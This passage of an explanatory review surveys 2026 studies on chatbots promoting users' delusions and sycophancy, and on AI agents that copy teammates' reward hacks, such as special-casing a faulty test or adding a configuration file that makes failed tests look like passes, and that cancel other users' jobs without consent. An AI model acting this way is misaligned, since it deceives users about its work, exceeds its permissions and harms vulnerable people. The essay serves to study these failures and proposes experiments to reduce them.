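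*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of newer models. It uses real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model parts of these conversations, each ending with a message from the user, and had it write the next reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. The table gives the percentage of replies with each type of behaviour.

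| Type of behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting delusions | 86 | 50 | 16 |
| Sycophancy | 62 | 36 | 21 |
| Presenting itself as a friend or partner | 67 | 36 | 11 |
| Facilitating harm | 12 | 7 | under 1 |

The difference between the last two columns is good evidence for the alignment explanation, since both models received the same messages from the same users. Newer models weren't always better, though. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, promoted delusions in 32 per cent of its replies, while the newer Grok 4.20 did so in 70 per cent.

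The first two columns are harder to compare. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. Much of this improvement is regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. The original product may also have used a different system prompt, memory of other chats or another version of the model.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested how soon models treat a user's situation as a possible mental health problem. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised a possible problem, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on day 6. GPT-4o took until day 22 and GPT-5.1 Instant until day 7. But GPT-5.1 never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, which had become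 part of the delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. They ran the script only once per model, so the exact days may be partly due to chance.

### The app and the API

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, using 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects. A third model played the user for 20 turns.

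In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, on a measure that combines frequency and severity. But GPT-4o was nearly twice as bad through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 was slightly better through the API. Testing only through the API, as most researchers do, would therefore have exaggerated how much the models differed for ordinary users.

The comparison assumes that the app and the API used the same weights, as OpenAI's documentation suggests. There is some doubt about this, because when the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. If OpenAI can change a model without changing its name, some effects that seem to come from the software could come from the weights.

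### Long conversations and memory

Moore and colleagues also tested how a longer conversation history affects a model's replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30 per cent of replies, rising to 41 per cent with 350 earlier messages added. In a separate analysis, 100 extra messages increased the promotion of delusions by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often the chatbot had already promoted them. That increase is much smaller than the 35-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, though some real conversations are far longer.

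Conversation length is part of the deployment context, but developers can train models to cope with it. OpenAI reports that its October models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Giving a model someone's old messages, as in OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations, can't show whether the model would have steered the conversation elsewhere much earlier.

Memory features carry information from one conversation to the next, so they might extend the same problem over months. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems can make models more sycophantic. The effect seems to vary between models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a stored profile of the user made GPT-4.1 Mini significantly more likely to agree with them but had no clear effect on GPT-5.1. OpenAI said that memory had worsened the April update's sycophancy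 in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In Kirk's trial, memory made little difference to people's attachment or health.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Families and other plaintiffs have sued AI companies over deaths and other harm. Moore and colleagues note allegations that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. According to Kirgis and colleagues, AI companies say they are trying to curb such behaviour and tend to treat the most extreme cases as individual tragedies. OpenAI has said its top priority is making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", and that it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

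The chat logs in such a case can show what the model wrote. Giving the same messages to other models could show whether they would have replied differently, but not whether the person would have survived with a different reply.

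## Agents that misbehave in the company of other agents

AI agents working in a team read one another's code, plans and messages, so much of their context comes from other models, whereas in a private chat much of it comes from a person. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating can spread this way.

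### Copying a teammate's cheat

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to write special cases for test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input. GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone.

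Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. A shared file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

This gap may overstate the influence of teammates, because nobody assigned agents to the two groups at random. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, so several members of a team might cheat on the same problem without copying each other. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone greatly increased cheating. Lone agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid also planted cheats, so that differences between problems could not explain the result, and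 one accepted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them went on to cheat. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copy less when a cheat is marked as rejected. But they also learn a method that works from seeing the cheat, and they still know it after the rejection.

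Cheating carried over to new tasks within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The effect mostly disappeared when the conversation ended, unlike the emergent misalignment that narrow training puts into a model's weights.

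Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but when they posted warnings it reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

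Warnings worked much less well when the file labelled the cheat as accepted. In teams, 82 per cent of agents ignored a warning in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Teams of agents can also be less aligned than single agents, even when no agent cheats. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this in consulting and software tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason by comparing one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running the same Claude model.

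In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

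The table shows how much safer other arrangements were than the ordinary team, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
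| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer with authority to change anyone's code, and the document was the manager's statement of safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, reducing it from 24.1 to 3.9 points. On the news task, the adjustment removed only 16 per cent of the advantage, and that reduction could be due to chance.

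The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but the agents decided for themselves whether to test and fix the program, so the 84 per cent is not a causal share. An agent more concerned about patients might have tested the program and also designed it more cautiously from the start.

How much of the variance in safety the model explained also depended on the task. On the sepsis task, the model explained 5 per cent and the arrangement another 16 per cent. On the news task, the model explained 24 per cent and the arrangement another 6 per cent.

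The team members may not have been badly aligned. A programmer who was told to write one module and leaves the others alone is following instructions. Training agents to intervene outside their own jobs could produce more of the open interference that some models showed in the summer 2026 simulations.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead assigned each agent to a different user. The users' requests competed for a scarce resource, and the researchers compared the team with a single agent serving everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

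| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

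The single agent does better partly because it receives every request directly. But in the clinic cases where facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5's team failed to book some urgent patients in time, and for 57 per cent of those patients, the agent handling them had all the facts. New instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients with alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions.

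Models also differed in how they treated other agents' users. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group. Most of the losses in this study came from poor coordination, so they provide little evidence about whether agents will break rules.

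### How much the models differed

In all three studies, each model's weights stayed the same while the agents around it changed, so context caused the changes in behaviour. Whether context mattered more than the model depends on which models are included. Vaid tested six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The table shows how the percentage of agents that cheated varied with the number of accepted cheats in the shared file.

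| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

If we split the variance in the first two columns as in the example of models A and B, context accounts for 77 per cent and the model for 18. In another of Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Adding a row of zeros for Opus reduces context's share to 35 per cent and raises the model's to 50.

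Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran a crossed experiment with a wider range of models. In the team chat, a scripted teammate wrote that it had cheated, wrote that it had reported the faulty test, or wrote nothing. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
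| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | 78 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73 | 78 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 73 | 83 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Here the model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance and the teammate for 1 per cent, although the teammate's message more than doubled DeepSeek's rate between the best and worst cases. One reason for the teammate's small share is that its message could not change several models' rates. The instructions banned editing the test file but did not mention special cases, and they said that three earlier attempts had failed. In 86 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the faulty test the first time the model ran the tests, before the teammate had written anything. Vaid's agents had a clearer rule and saw working code with an official label, so their teammates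 had more opportunity to influence them.

Claude models can also pick up cheating from other agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed 14 models ten pieces of code from an agent that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in under 1 per cent. However, when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to cheat in 25 per cent of cases. Some of the weaker models may have had cheating rates near zero because they couldn't implement the cheat.

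### A flaw in one model becomes the next one's circumstances

In Hu's experiment, the researchers taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, facts about how software tests work, then rewarded it for passing tests. It learned to cheat by adding a configuration file that makes failed tests look like passes. When the researchers left out either stage, the model's code led to almost no cheating by other models. Training one model therefore changed how another behaved, even though the second model's weights stayed the same.

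This makes the two explanations harder to separate than in a case like Grok's, where people wrote the posts and the instructions. Opus 4.7, considered alone, cheated because of its context, but in the system as a whole the cheating traces back to the small model's training.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should grow as agents pass work along. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions, and a small share x of them are cheats. The agent then has a chance of about kx of seeing a cheat. Let θ be the chance that an agent who sees one cheats too, and u the chance that an agent who sees none passes honestly. Among the next submissions to pass, the share of cheats will be about kxθ/u, so each step multiplies it by

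R = kθ / u

With k = 5, θ = 10 per cent and u = 80 per cent, R is 0.63 and cheating declines. On harder tasks, where u is 30 per cent, R is 1.67 and cheating grows, because there is less honest work to dilute it. Training that halved θ would lower R to 0.83 on these tasks. Whether cheating spreads can therefore depend on the difficulty of the work and on modest changes in how readily a model copies.

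Experiments with planted cheats understate how much a better model could reduce cheating across a whole team. The teammate's cheat stays in place whichever model is tested, but a company that replaced every agent with the better model would also remove many of the cheats that other agents copy.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether agents misbehave because of other agents' influence or because of their own existing tendencies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive to what they read there.

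### Would training against imitation remove the effect?

None of these studies retrained the agents that copied others. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to answer quiz questions after seeing other agents' answers. The best training method improved overall performance but made the models less robust to social influence.

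Making models resist their peers' mistakes may also make them reject useful corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, gave 23 models the answers of unanimous but mistaken peers. On general-knowledge questions, the models abandoned between 1.8 and 83.7 per cent of their correct answers for the peers' wrong one. Prompts that made models less likely to adopt wrong answers also made them less likely to accept correct ones. The strongest published method increased the share of right answers kept by 7.9 points but reduced the share of useful corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Having models reason before answering improved both, but only on questions where they could work out the answer.

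An agent might resist a teammate's cheating more easily than a teammate's wrong answer, because it can check the teammate's code against a rule in its own instructions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on, offers some support for this. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to such ideas. But the warning is also part of the context, so this result doesn't show what training would do.

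A crossed experiment could settle the question. Researchers would start with a model that teammates clearly influence, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and make four copies:

- one with no further training
- one trained on ordinary programming examples, to control for the extra training
- one trained on examples of agents declining to copy a teammate's cheat
- one trained on explanations of why passing a faulty test deceives the user, with no teammates in the examples.

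Every copy would then work under five separate conditions: alone, with an honest teammate, with an accepted cheat in view, with the same cheat shown as an anonymous snippet, and with a teammate that offers a correct solution the agent hadn't come up with. The researchers would repeat the tests in an unrelated job, such as approving expense claims, and check that each copy could still write the cheat when told it was allowed.

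If the third copy stopped cheating on programming problems but still copied false expense claims, it would have learned something specific to the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done with blackmail. If it also ignored its teammates' correct solutions, the training would have taught it to disregard their work without making it honest. If the fourth copy behaved well in both jobs and still learned from its teammates, that would be strong evidence that alignment training can remove this effect of context.

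The last step would be to test teams in which none, half or all of the agents have been retrained, to show how much the benefit extends to agents that haven't been. This would take more than Vaid's usual 84 runs per condition, because seeing no cheats in 84 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent. If 16 agents each cheated independently at that rate, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one cheat for the others to copy.
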